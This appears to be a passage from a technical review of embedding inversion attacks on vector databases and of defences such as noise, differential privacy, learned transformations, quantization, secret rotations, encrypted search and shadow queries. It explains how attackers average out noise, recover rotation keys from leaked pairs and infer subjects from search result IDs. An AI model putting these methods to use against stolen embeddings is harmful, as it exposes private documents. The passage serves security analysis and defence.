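Their solution is to clean the vectors before inverting them. An attacker would normally train a denoiser, a network that removes noise, by comparing its output with clean vectors. Wang and colleagues instead use a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the denoiser's average error without the clean vector:

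$$L=|h(y)-y|^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

Here y is the noisy vector and h(y) is the denoiser's output. The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input, summed over all d numbers in the vector. If a denoiser returns y unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is d, so L equals dσ², or 0.077 for GTR-base, which is the squared length of the noise it failed to remove. A denoiser that ignores its input has a divergence of 0 but a larger first term. Training minimises L by balancing the two terms.

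The attacker then trains vec2text on denoised vectors, and adjusts the denoiser along with vec2text's first network so that the denoiser keeps the details needed to reconstruct the original text. The training set contained up to 7 million web passages, search queries and forum answers. The table gives BLEU scores on 32-token texts.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 43.9 |
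| vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| vec2text with the denoiser | 48.8 | 31.5 |

With the denoiser, the attack's BLEU score on noisy vectors was more than 70% of its score on clean ones. The attack also worked on some subjects outside the training data. On medical exam questions, BLEU was 48.7 with noise and 66.9 without. On news, it was low both with noise (7.9) and without (10.2).

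The denoiser on its own moves the vectors only slightly, raising their average cosine with the clean GTR-base vectors from 0.918 to 0.932. Most of the gain seems to come from giving vec2text more consistent input. (The 0.918 is below the 0.96 that the formula predicts. It would fit if these GTR-base vectors had a length of about 0.64 instead of 1, which makes the same noise count for more.)

Keeping the noise level σ secret wouldn't help much. Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who sends one text ten times can estimate σ to within about 1%, and their attack doesn't need an exact value. The attack still had a BLEU score of 39.7 when it was trained for a noise level of 0.01 and used on vectors with 0.02.

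In the same experiments, ZSinvert did far worse than Zhang and colleagues had found, scoring an F1 of 15 on GTR-base. Its reconstructions had a cosine of 0.86 with their targets, so it found texts with similar vectors but the wrong words. Noise in the vectors of its guesses may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues' attacker could query a clean model.

### Noise at the interface and noise in the database

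If an interface adds fresh noise to every reply, an attacker can send the same text repeatedly and average the vectors. Averaging n replies divides the noise by √n, so 100 replies reduce noise of 0.01 to 0.001. Sending each guess in a full vec2text search 100 times would raise the fees for 1,000 text-embedding-3-small vectors from $1.65 to $165. That might deter an attacker with a million vectors to read, but not one with a few hundred valuable ones.

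An attacker can average out the noise only for texts they choose. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker has just one noisy copy of the vector of a hidden text and can't ask for another. Noise in the database therefore protects the text better than noise at the interface.

A provider could block averaging by always adding the same noise to the vector for a given text, for example by calculating the noise from the text and a secret key. But embedding a correct guess would then return exactly the stored vector, and a cosine of 1 would again confirm the guess. To avoid this, the noise would also have to differ between accounts.

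A customer who adds noise to its own vectors can't control the model's interface, so a thief can open an account and query the clean model, as Zhang and colleagues assume. The thief can then embed millions of their own texts, add noise to the results and train a denoiser on the pairs of clean and noisy vectors. Wang and colleagues' attacker had no such pairs, so their results may understate the danger to customers of commercial models.

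Stored noise also stays fixed only if the customer adds it once. If a company embeds its documents again for each backup and adds new noise each time, or stores the same paragraph in 50 contracts, a thief would have several noisy copies of the same vector. At σ = 0.01 and 768 dimensions, two copies would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, which could make them easy to spot, and the thief could average them to reduce the noise. A database that keeps clean vectors and adds noise on each read has the same weakness.

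### Differential privacy

The customer in these tests chose σ by trial and error. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that instead limits how much a noisy result can reveal about the data behind it. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) gives the condition for a randomised procedure M, which must hold for any two inputs x and x′ and any output o:

$$\Pr[M(x)=o]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=o]$$

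The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, no output is more than 1.11 times as likely for one text as for another, so an attacker learns almost nothing from seeing it. With ε = 10, an output can be 22,000 times as likely for one text as for another. Researchers call ε a budget because every release of the same data uses up more of it, just as an attacker who averages several noisy copies can remove more of the noise.

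In local differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before sharing it, so they don't have to trust whoever collects it. This suits a company that sends vectors to a hosted database. But as *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) explains, the local condition applies to every pair of inputs, however different. A search system that met it with a small privacy budget ε could hardly distinguish an invoice from a recipe. Metric differential privacy relaxes the condition by multiplying ε by the distance between the two vectors, so only similar texts have to be hard to tell apart.

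Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text against two mechanisms that satisfy metric differential privacy. The Laplace mechanism adds noise in a random direction, while the Purkayastha mechanism picks a new direction for the vector, favouring directions close to the original. Kim and colleagues report the privacy budget ε divided by the number of dimensions d. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) gives the Laplace mechanism's average squared error as d(d + 1)/ε², so the noise has a typical length of about d/ε, the inverse of the figure Kim and colleagues report.

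The table shows ROUGE-L on medical abstracts. The scores without a defence match those Kim and colleagues report for text-embedding-3-small, so they presumably used that model. The noise lengths and cosines follow from the Laplace formula and assume vectors of length 1.

| ε/d | Noise length | Cosine with the original | Zero2Text, Laplace | Zero2Text, Purkayastha | ALGEN, Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
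| No defence | 0 | 1 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 | 13.8 | 13.5 | 9.6 |

At ε/d = 4, the noise vector is about as long as the Gaussian noise that severely degraded vec2text's results on GTR-base, but Zero2Text lost only 2% of its score. Like ZSinvert, Zero2Text ranks guesses by similarity. It also produces only rough paraphrases, so its score has less room to fall.

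Kim and colleagues conclude that these defences don't work, noting that Zero2Text under the strongest noise still does about as well as ALGEN with no defence. In the text, they attribute a ROUGE-L of 13.75 at that setting to the Purkayastha mechanism, but their table lists that score under Laplace and gives 13.50 for Purkayastha. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that they didn't measure search quality. Noise of length 4 spread over 1,536 numbers is about 0.1 per number, the level that destroyed search on GTR-base. The strongest setting halves the attack's score but probably makes the database useless. The interesting settings are ε/d = 1 and 0.5, where the attack begins to weaken and search might partly survive, but nobody can judge them without search scores.

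The mathematical guarantee is also very weak at all of these settings. With 1,536 dimensions, ε/d = 0.25 gives a privacy budget of ε = 384. The toy model's vectors for "The invoice is overdue" and "Payment is late" are 0.47 apart once scaled to length 1, so an output could be e¹⁸¹ times as likely for one as for the other. Any protection in the table comes from the size of the noise rather than from the guarantee, and a customer could get much the same protection from Gaussian noise.

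Noise may protect some languages less than others. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found noise works less well in multilingual settings.

### Defences that learn what to change

Random noise damages useful and sensitive information alike, whereas a learned defence aims to damage mainly the sensitive part. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents one called Eguard, which uses a network of 24 transformer layers to convert each vector into a new one of the same length. The customer stores the new vector.

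They train the network to reduce the mutual information between the new vector and the text, meaning how much can be learned about one from the other, while keeping the new vector useful for a particular task. To estimate the mutual information, they first use a separate network to turn the text into numbers. As written, their equations maximise the mutual information, which would help the attacker, but the results suggest that the mistake is in the equations and not in the method.

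The attacker in the tests was a version of GPT-2 trained to write out the text behind a vector. The table shows results for vectors from T5 and compares them with those of a defence based on local differential privacy.

| | Attacker's F1, film reviews | Accuracy at judging reviews | Attacker's F1, questions | Accuracy at finding similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 93.9 | 94.3% | 98.2 | 96.9% |
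| Local differential privacy | 6.8 | 54.6% | 23.5 | 50.2% |
| Eguard | 4.8 | 93.8% | 3.6 | 96.7% |

Results on three other models were similar. Eguard also cut the attacker's F1 on three OpenAI models from 84–94 to about 5 or less, but Liu and colleagues don't report how useful those vectors remained.

These numbers look almost too good. The undefended attack scored exactly 93.9 on film reviews for all four open models, which is surprising for such different networks, whereas Morris and colleagues got an F1 of only 47 from a GPT-2 attack on GTR-base.

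The choice of tasks also favours Eguard. A vector that recorded only whether a review was positive would be enough to classify reviews, and nobody could recover the text from it. A search system has to answer questions that nobody anticipated, so its vectors can't discard everything irrelevant to one task. The question-matching test is the closest to search, but Liu and colleagues trained the defence for that task too.

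Eguard was tested against two attackers who knew about the defence. One trained on large numbers of protected vectors and reached an F1 of about 6. The other trained a network to undo Eguard's conversion of the vectors and recovered less than 8% of tokens. Both tests covered only film reviews. Neither attacker guessed texts, ran the guesses through Eguard and compared the results with the stolen vector, as ZSinvert would. That attack might work well for anyone who has a copy of Eguard, if protected vectors still place similar texts close together.

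Eguard also transferred poorly to embedding models it hadn't trained on, so a customer would need to retrain it after switching models. Training Eguard took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch as training for the task alone.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) adds noise but learns its direction. A network picks out a sensitive direction, and the method adds a perturbation of fixed length at right angles to it. The network learns by trial and error from a reward that is higher when the new vector stays close to the original, when a classifier finds less sign of personal information in it, and when it lies near the centre of a cluster of other vectors. Since every perturbation has the same length, the closeness part of the reward is constant and has no effect on what the network learns.

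Tang and colleagues ran vec2text on the protected vectors. TextCrafter cut its BLEU from between 59 and 91 to below 3 on the four data sets, about as low as Gaussian noise of 0.1 did. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that used the vectors:

| Data set | No defence | TextCrafter | Gaussian noise of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial news | 95.5% | 76% | 65% |
| Side effects of drugs | 98% | 75% | 63% |
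| Film reviews | 98.5% | 79% | 73% |
| General news | 86% | 74.5% | 63.5% |

TextCrafter works better than equally strong random noise, but it lowers accuracy by 11 to 23 points on tasks much easier than search. Tang and colleagues criticise Gaussian noise because adaptive attackers soon learn to filter it out, yet they tested TextCrafter only against vec2text, without training the attack on protected vectors. Their mathematical guarantees limit how far the vector moves, but not how much an attacker could learn from it.

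### Shorter and less precise vectors

Many customers already alter their vectors to save storage. They may keep only the first few hundred numbers or store each number with fewer digits. Both changes discard information that an attacker might want.

Seputis and Langerak tested 8-bit precision on GTR-base. They scaled each vector so that its largest number became 127, rounded every number to an integer, and scaled the vector back. They then attacked the vectors with vec2text, which had been trained on full-precision vectors.

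| Collection | Search quality, full precision | Search quality, 8-bit | BLEU, full precision | BLEU, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArguAna | 28.1 | 28.1 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 20.7 | 20.6 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus | 24.6 | 24.5 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 84.4 | 84.4 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 26.1 | 25.6 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

This looks like protection with no downside, but rounding seems too small a change to explain it. In a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, a typical number is about 0.04 and the largest might be 0.12. The steps between rounded values are about 0.001, so the rounding error has a length below 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a length of about 0.03, and it reduced vec2text's BLEU by only 10%. GTR-base vectors may contain a few unusually large numbers, which would make the steps coarser, or something else in the test may have hurt the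 attack.

Seputis and Langerak expect that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train on rounded vectors and recover some of the lost detail. Rounding also isn't random, so the attacker can round the vector of each guess in the same way, and the right text will still match exactly.

Storing only the sign of each number, which takes one bit, discards much more information. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) found that this made vectors significantly worse at every kind of task, while 8-bit precision combined with shortening the vectors worked well.

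Shortening vectors reduces search quality little for models trained with Matryoshka representation learning, such as OpenAI's. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), vectors cut from 768 numbers to 256 kept 99.9% of their search quality in a code search test, and vectors cut to 64 kept 93.5%. Neither of these works ran an inversion attack. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test shortened vectors, and write that isolating the effect of length would require comparing different lengths from the same model.

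Moderately shortening the vectors is unlikely to give much protection. A vector of 256 numbers at 8 bits each holds 2,048 bits, and 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 need at most 476, so the vector could still hold a short text several times over. An attacker who guesses the text and checks each guess by comparing vectors can also shorten the vectors of the guesses to match.

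## Encrypting vectors and restricting who can read them

Every inversion attack starts from a stolen vector, so a customer can prevent them all by keeping the vectors from being stolen. Passwords and permissions provide most of this protection. Encryption helps when someone gets in anyway, or when the customer doesn't trust the company that hosts the database. It is hard to use here because a search system has to compare vectors, and ordinary encryption destroys the similarities between them.

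### Secret rotations and scaling

The schemes that need the least computation use a secret key to transform every vector in a way that preserves the comparisons between them. Dubiński and colleagues' defence against copying shuffles the numbers in each vector differently for each account. A customer can do something similar without the provider's help by rotating every vector before storing it.

Take a model that returns only two numbers per text, and a customer whose secret is a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x):

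| Text | Vector from the model | Stored vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The invoice is overdue | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Payment is late | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| The cat is asleep | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of invoice and payment is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 before and after the turn. The cosine of payment and cat stays at 0.28, and that of invoice and cat stays at 0. If the customer turns each query the same way, every search returns the same results as before.

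As with shuffled numbers, a thief who doesn't know the secret can get a perfect score for a wrong guess, because the stored cat vector is exactly what the model returns for the invoice text.

The same thing works in any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies each vector by a grid of numbers R for which RᵀR is the identity, so

$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry)=x^{\top}R^{\top}R\,y=x\cdot y$$

Rotating vectors preserves the pattern of cosines between them, which vec2vec uses to translate between models without any known texts. A rotated copy of a known model's vectors should be easier to translate than another model's vectors, because the patterns match exactly.

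Leaked text-vector pairs make the rotation even easier to undo. In the example, a thief who learns that the invoice text has the stored vector (−0.8, 0.6) can work out the quarter turn from that one pair. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured how many pairs an attacker needs to recover the rotation for vectors of 192 numbers from a small open model. The attack uses Procrustes, a standard calculation for finding the rotation that best fits the known pairs.

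| Known pairs | Average cosine between the recovered and true vectors | Right document ranked first among 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% |

A thief with as many pairs as dimensions can recover the key, and the rotation then protects nothing. Far fewer pairs are enough to check whether the database contains a document the thief already has. Kurilenko also ran vec2text on the realigned vectors, and it recovered no document exactly. But it did no better on vectors that had never been rotated, so its failure is little evidence that the rotation protects the text.

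Scaling is weaker. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* discusses an earlier proposal to multiply every vector by one secret number. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 7 gives (4.2, 5.6), and a thief can recover the original by dividing the result by its length, 7.

Kurilenko's own scheme, SHARD, uses many rotations. It leaves a short first part of each vector readable for rough searching, sorts the documents into cells, and rotates the rest of each vector with its cell's own key, so pairs leaked from one cell don't help with another. Search quality stayed within 0.009 nDCG of the unprotected system, on a scale of 0 to 1. In a test with vec2text, hiding the key cut token F1 from 66.5 to 24.2, but eight known pairs and a longer readable part reversed much of that drop. Kurilenko doesn't claim that the scheme guarantees privacy.

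### Broken schemes from language models

More complicated transformations have failed too. In *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a scheme for protecting private text sent to a language model in the cloud. The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The user disguises the table with a secret glide-reflection, shuffles its rows, and sends text in a matching code. The attacker is the company running the model, which knows the public model the table came from and tries to match each disguised vector to its token.

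The operation is

$$e'=e-2\,\frac{e\cdot l}{l\cdot l}\,l+t$$

where l and t are secret vectors. In the designers' software, all the numbers in l are the same, and so are all the numbers in t. The formula therefore shifts every number in e by the same amount. If t is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the vector (2, 1, 2) becomes (−1, −2, −1), and the differences between neighbouring numbers are still −1 and 1.

Lin and colleagues compared these differences with those in the public model and identified 100% of the tokens on three language models, even after ten rounds of the operation and further training. The designers had tested only a direct comparison of the vectors, which identified almost no tokens. Choosing different numbers within l and t would remove the flaw, but Lin and colleagues found that this cut the language model's accuracy to nearly 50%.

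*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) describes a similarly successful attack on shuffling. The attack recovered prompts almost perfectly from a language model's shuffled internal states, breaking three published privacy schemes.

These figures don't apply to document databases, where one vector stands for a whole text and the thief has no complete list of candidates to match it against. But the same weakness exists there. Lin and colleagues trace it to a quantity that the attacker can calculate without the key and look up in the public model. The cosines between vectors are such a quantity, and any scheme that preserves search leaves them available. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) adds that an attacker can learn a fixed transformation from matched pairs, and sometimes without them.

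### Searching encrypted vectors

Cryptographers have designed schemes in which the company hosting the database does the searching but can't read the vectors. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* compares four of them on the same server:

- SAP multiplies each vector by a secret factor and adds a little noise. The host can compare the results directly, as if they were ordinary vectors.
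- EMVP encrypts the stored vectors and the query. The host multiplies them together in encrypted form and returns encrypted scores, which only the customer can read.
- BNTM works similarly, and the customer can also check that the host did the calculation honestly.
- Tiptoe also hides which part of the database a query concerns, by making the host compute over all of it every time.

The tests used 8.8 million web passages, and the speeds below are for searches that found about 90% of the true nearest neighbours.

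| Scheme | What the host can still see | Queries per second | Data returned per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No encryption | Everything | 48.7 | 80 bytes |
| SAP | Roughly which vectors are close together, and which records each search returns | 53.4 | 80 bytes |
| EMVP | Which buckets each query searches | 12.0 | 126 MB |
| BNTM | Which buckets each query searches | 1.1 | 1.6 MB |
| Tiptoe | Neither | 0.02 (estimated) | 74 KB |

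Tiptoe was too slow to run at this size, and on a smaller collection it found only 28% of the nearest neighbours. It searches one bucket per query and stores the numbers at low precision, and the benchmark left out two features that Tiptoe uses to improve accuracy.

The speed tests in which SAP appears to add no overhead ran it with the noise turned off, a setting the benchmark describes as insecure. Noise doesn't slow the search down, but it makes it less accurate. The search found 93% of the nearest neighbours without noise, 82% at a medium setting and 70% at the strongest.

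EMVP's fourfold slowdown also excludes network time, because the customer's software and the host's ran on the same machine. Sending the 126 MB reply over a 100-megabit connection would take about ten seconds. EMVP would suit a company whose search software sits in the same data centre as the database, but it would be a poor fit for a phone app.

Fully homomorphic encryption is the more general approach. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to compute a dot product. It is accurate but slow. Kurilenko used a common homomorphic scheme, CKKS, to encrypt the query, but not the stored vectors, while scoring 128 candidate documents. The largest error in any score was about two millionths, but a typical query took between 2.4 and 3 seconds and returned 30 MB. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) describes a homomorphic search system that its designers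 tested on small sets of candidates because it required so much computation.

Encrypted search can handle large databases if it skips most of the vectors. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, search a billion vectors with an encrypted query by shortening the vectors and scoring only a few buckets. But someone who saw which buckets the system opened could reconstruct 72% of the map of which buckets are neighbours. Decoy buckets help only if they stay the same each time, presumably because changing decoys make the real bucket stand out when someone repeats a query. Fixed decoys cut the figure to about 2%.

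### What search results reveal

Even perfect encryption of the vectors doesn't hide the search results. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a host that can't read any vector, query or document but sees the ID numbers of the records each search returns. Its attack, SAGE, measures how often two records come back together, using the same Jaccard index as Raelijohn and colleagues. If four queries return at least one of the two records and one of those queries returns both, the pair scores 0.25. Records that score highly with each other form groups that tend to be about the same subject.

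The host then needs some outside knowledge to name the groups. Given the subjects of 1% of the records, SAGE assigned the right subject to between 28% and 84% of records, depending on the collection. Given only an estimate of how common each subject was, it labeled 67% of news articles and 36% of Yahoo Answers questions correctly. In a hospital database, this could reveal which records are about cardiology and which users search for them, but none of the text.

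The attack also worked on Quiver, a search program that uses SAP's type of encryption. The attack applies to any scheme that shows the host the same record IDs from one query to the next. With EMVP and BNTM, the customer's own software picks the top results, so the host sees only the buckets. But the host would still learn which documents matched if the customer then fetched them from it.

### Trusted hardware

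Some processors, such as Intel chips with SGX, can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't read. The vectors are encrypted everywhere else, and inside the enclave the search runs on unencrypted vectors at nearly full speed, according to *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing. The paper found no published vector search in an enclave with comparable measurements, so the actual overhead is unknown.

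### Shadow Queries

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* instead proposes a database that never contains the documents' vectors. The paper assumes the attacker has stolen the database or works for its host, and can send any text to the embedding model.

Before uploading anything, the customer asks a language model to write ten queries that someone might use to find each document. The customer embeds these shadow queries, shuffles those from all the documents together, and keeps a list of which query belongs to which document. A user's search finds the closest shadow queries, and the list identifies their documents. One example document summarizes a study of the protein TSPAN7 in a blood cancer, and its shadow queries include "Role of TSPAN7 in bone marrow homing of myeloma cells."

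The method also sorts the candidate queries into clusters and picks one from each, so that the chosen queries vary. But in the tests, the language model wrote ten candidates and the software sorted them into ten clusters, so this step discarded nothing.

The researchers ran vec2text on GTR-base vectors from ten BEIR collections, with every document cut to 32 tokens. The table shows averages over the ten collections. Word overlap is ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, and every column uses a scale from 0 to 100.

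| | Word overlap with the document | BLEU | Search quality (nDCG@10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 91.2 | 75.3 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 39.5 | 6.2 | 42.9 |
| Shadow queries | 27.1 | 2.3 | 41.5 |
| Shadow queries, informed attacker | 33.8 | 8.2 | 41.5 |

The informed attacker, who knows how the defence works, takes a vector, finds the nine most similar ones, runs vec2text on all ten, and asks the same language model to write a document that would fit the results. This recovers somewhat more, but the ten vectors don't always belong to the same document, because a document's ten queries cover different aspects of it. A thief who also stole the list linking queries to documents would know which vectors belong together. The paper doesn't test that case, so the customer should store the list separately from the database.

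The recovery scores probably understate the danger because they measure how much of the document's wording the attacker gets. A query such as "Treatment options for HIV-positive employee" can reveal a document's most sensitive fact while sharing few of its words. Together, the ten queries contained 48% to 80% of the words in a document.

The attack was also poorly suited to this defence because its vec2text network had learned to generate texts of exactly 32 tokens, and shadow queries are much shorter. Even without any defence, the network's BLEU score was only 31 on Quora's short questions, compared with 60 to 93 on the other collections. A network trained on short questions would probably recover shadow queries far better, since Morris and colleagues' OpenAI version recovered short questions almost perfectly.

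Search quality fell by 1.6 points on average, but by 7.5 on ArguAna and 6.2 on Quora. With full-length documents, it rose by 5.8 points on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, but the researchers had also tuned the method on SciFact. They didn't run the attack on full-length documents.

The main overhead is storage. A million documents take up about 6 GB as text-embedding-3-small vectors and would take up 61 GB as shadow queries. The customer also has to run a large language model once for every document. The researchers used one with 32 billion parameters and don't report how long it took to run.

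### Permissions, separation and deletion

Most companies will rely on simpler controls. OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses mainly recommends giving the vector store its own detailed permissions and keeping different groups' data strictly apart. It also recommends classifying data by sensitivity when combining sources, accepting documents only from trusted sources, and keeping search logs that nobody can alter. It does not recommend noise or special encryption against inversion.

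Many companies store several customers' or departments' vectors in one database. If those vectors aren't kept separate, a search by one group can return another's documents even without an attack. The software should check what the user may see before it searches, which is one of the main recommendations in OWASP's 2026 edition, according to Cyber Security News. Filtering the answer afterwards is riskier because the language model has already processed the documents.

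In that edition, the entry fell from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged, according to the security company Invicti. OWASP based the ranking mainly on a vote but also checked it against 7,714 recorded incidents. NIST's taxonomy is less useful here because it focuses on training data.

UpGuard found 406 Chroma databases that returned data to anyone who asked. Requiring a login would have prevented this, but encryption would not have if the databases decrypted the vectors for each request, as is usual. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that the major vendors encrypt vectors only on disk and in transit. The vectors are unencrypted in memory, and anyone with permission to query the database can read them. Disk encryption therefore protects against a stolen drive or backup file, but not a stolen password.

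Deletion rules should treat a vector like the text it came from. Elaasar and Lopes warn that organisations may be retaining recoverable text without realising it if they delete their documents but keep the vectors. The rules should also cover vectors in caches and old backups. A stolen vector that can't be read this year may become readable once someone publishes a better attack.

Search logs need protecting as well. A log that records which documents each query returned contains exactly the information SAGE uses.

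### Comparison with query-only access

The table compares these defences with query-only access. The last column applies when only the defence in that row has failed.

| Defence | What it protects | Who has to act | Cost | What remains if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query-only access | The model's parameters | The embedding provider | Customers can't run the model themselves | A thief with the parameters still needs the vectors |
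| Permissions and separate databases | The vectors, and any text stored with them | The customer and the database host | Mostly staff time | The thief has the vectors and must invert them |
| Disk encryption | Vectors on stolen drives and backups | The database host | Little | Permissions still stop anyone who tries to log in |
| Secret rotation | Vectors, until pairs leak or someone aligns them | The customer | Almost none | The vectors are as readable as ordinary ones |
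| Encrypted search (EMVP) | Stored vectors and queries | The customer, and a host that supports it | A quarter of the speed and 126 MB per query | A thief with the key can read every vector |
| Shadow queries | The documents' wording | The customer | Ten times the storage, and a language model run per document | The thief can read questions about each document |

The provider controls only the first row. Customers have to arrange the others with their database host, and they may not bother if they assume that a secret model makes the vectors safe.

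The defences also fail together more often than the table suggests. If a customer stores the rotation key on the same server as the vectors, a thief who breaks into that server can take both. The application's configuration file often contains the database password and the key for the embedding service, so a thief who steals it can get the vectors and query the model that made them at the victim's expense.
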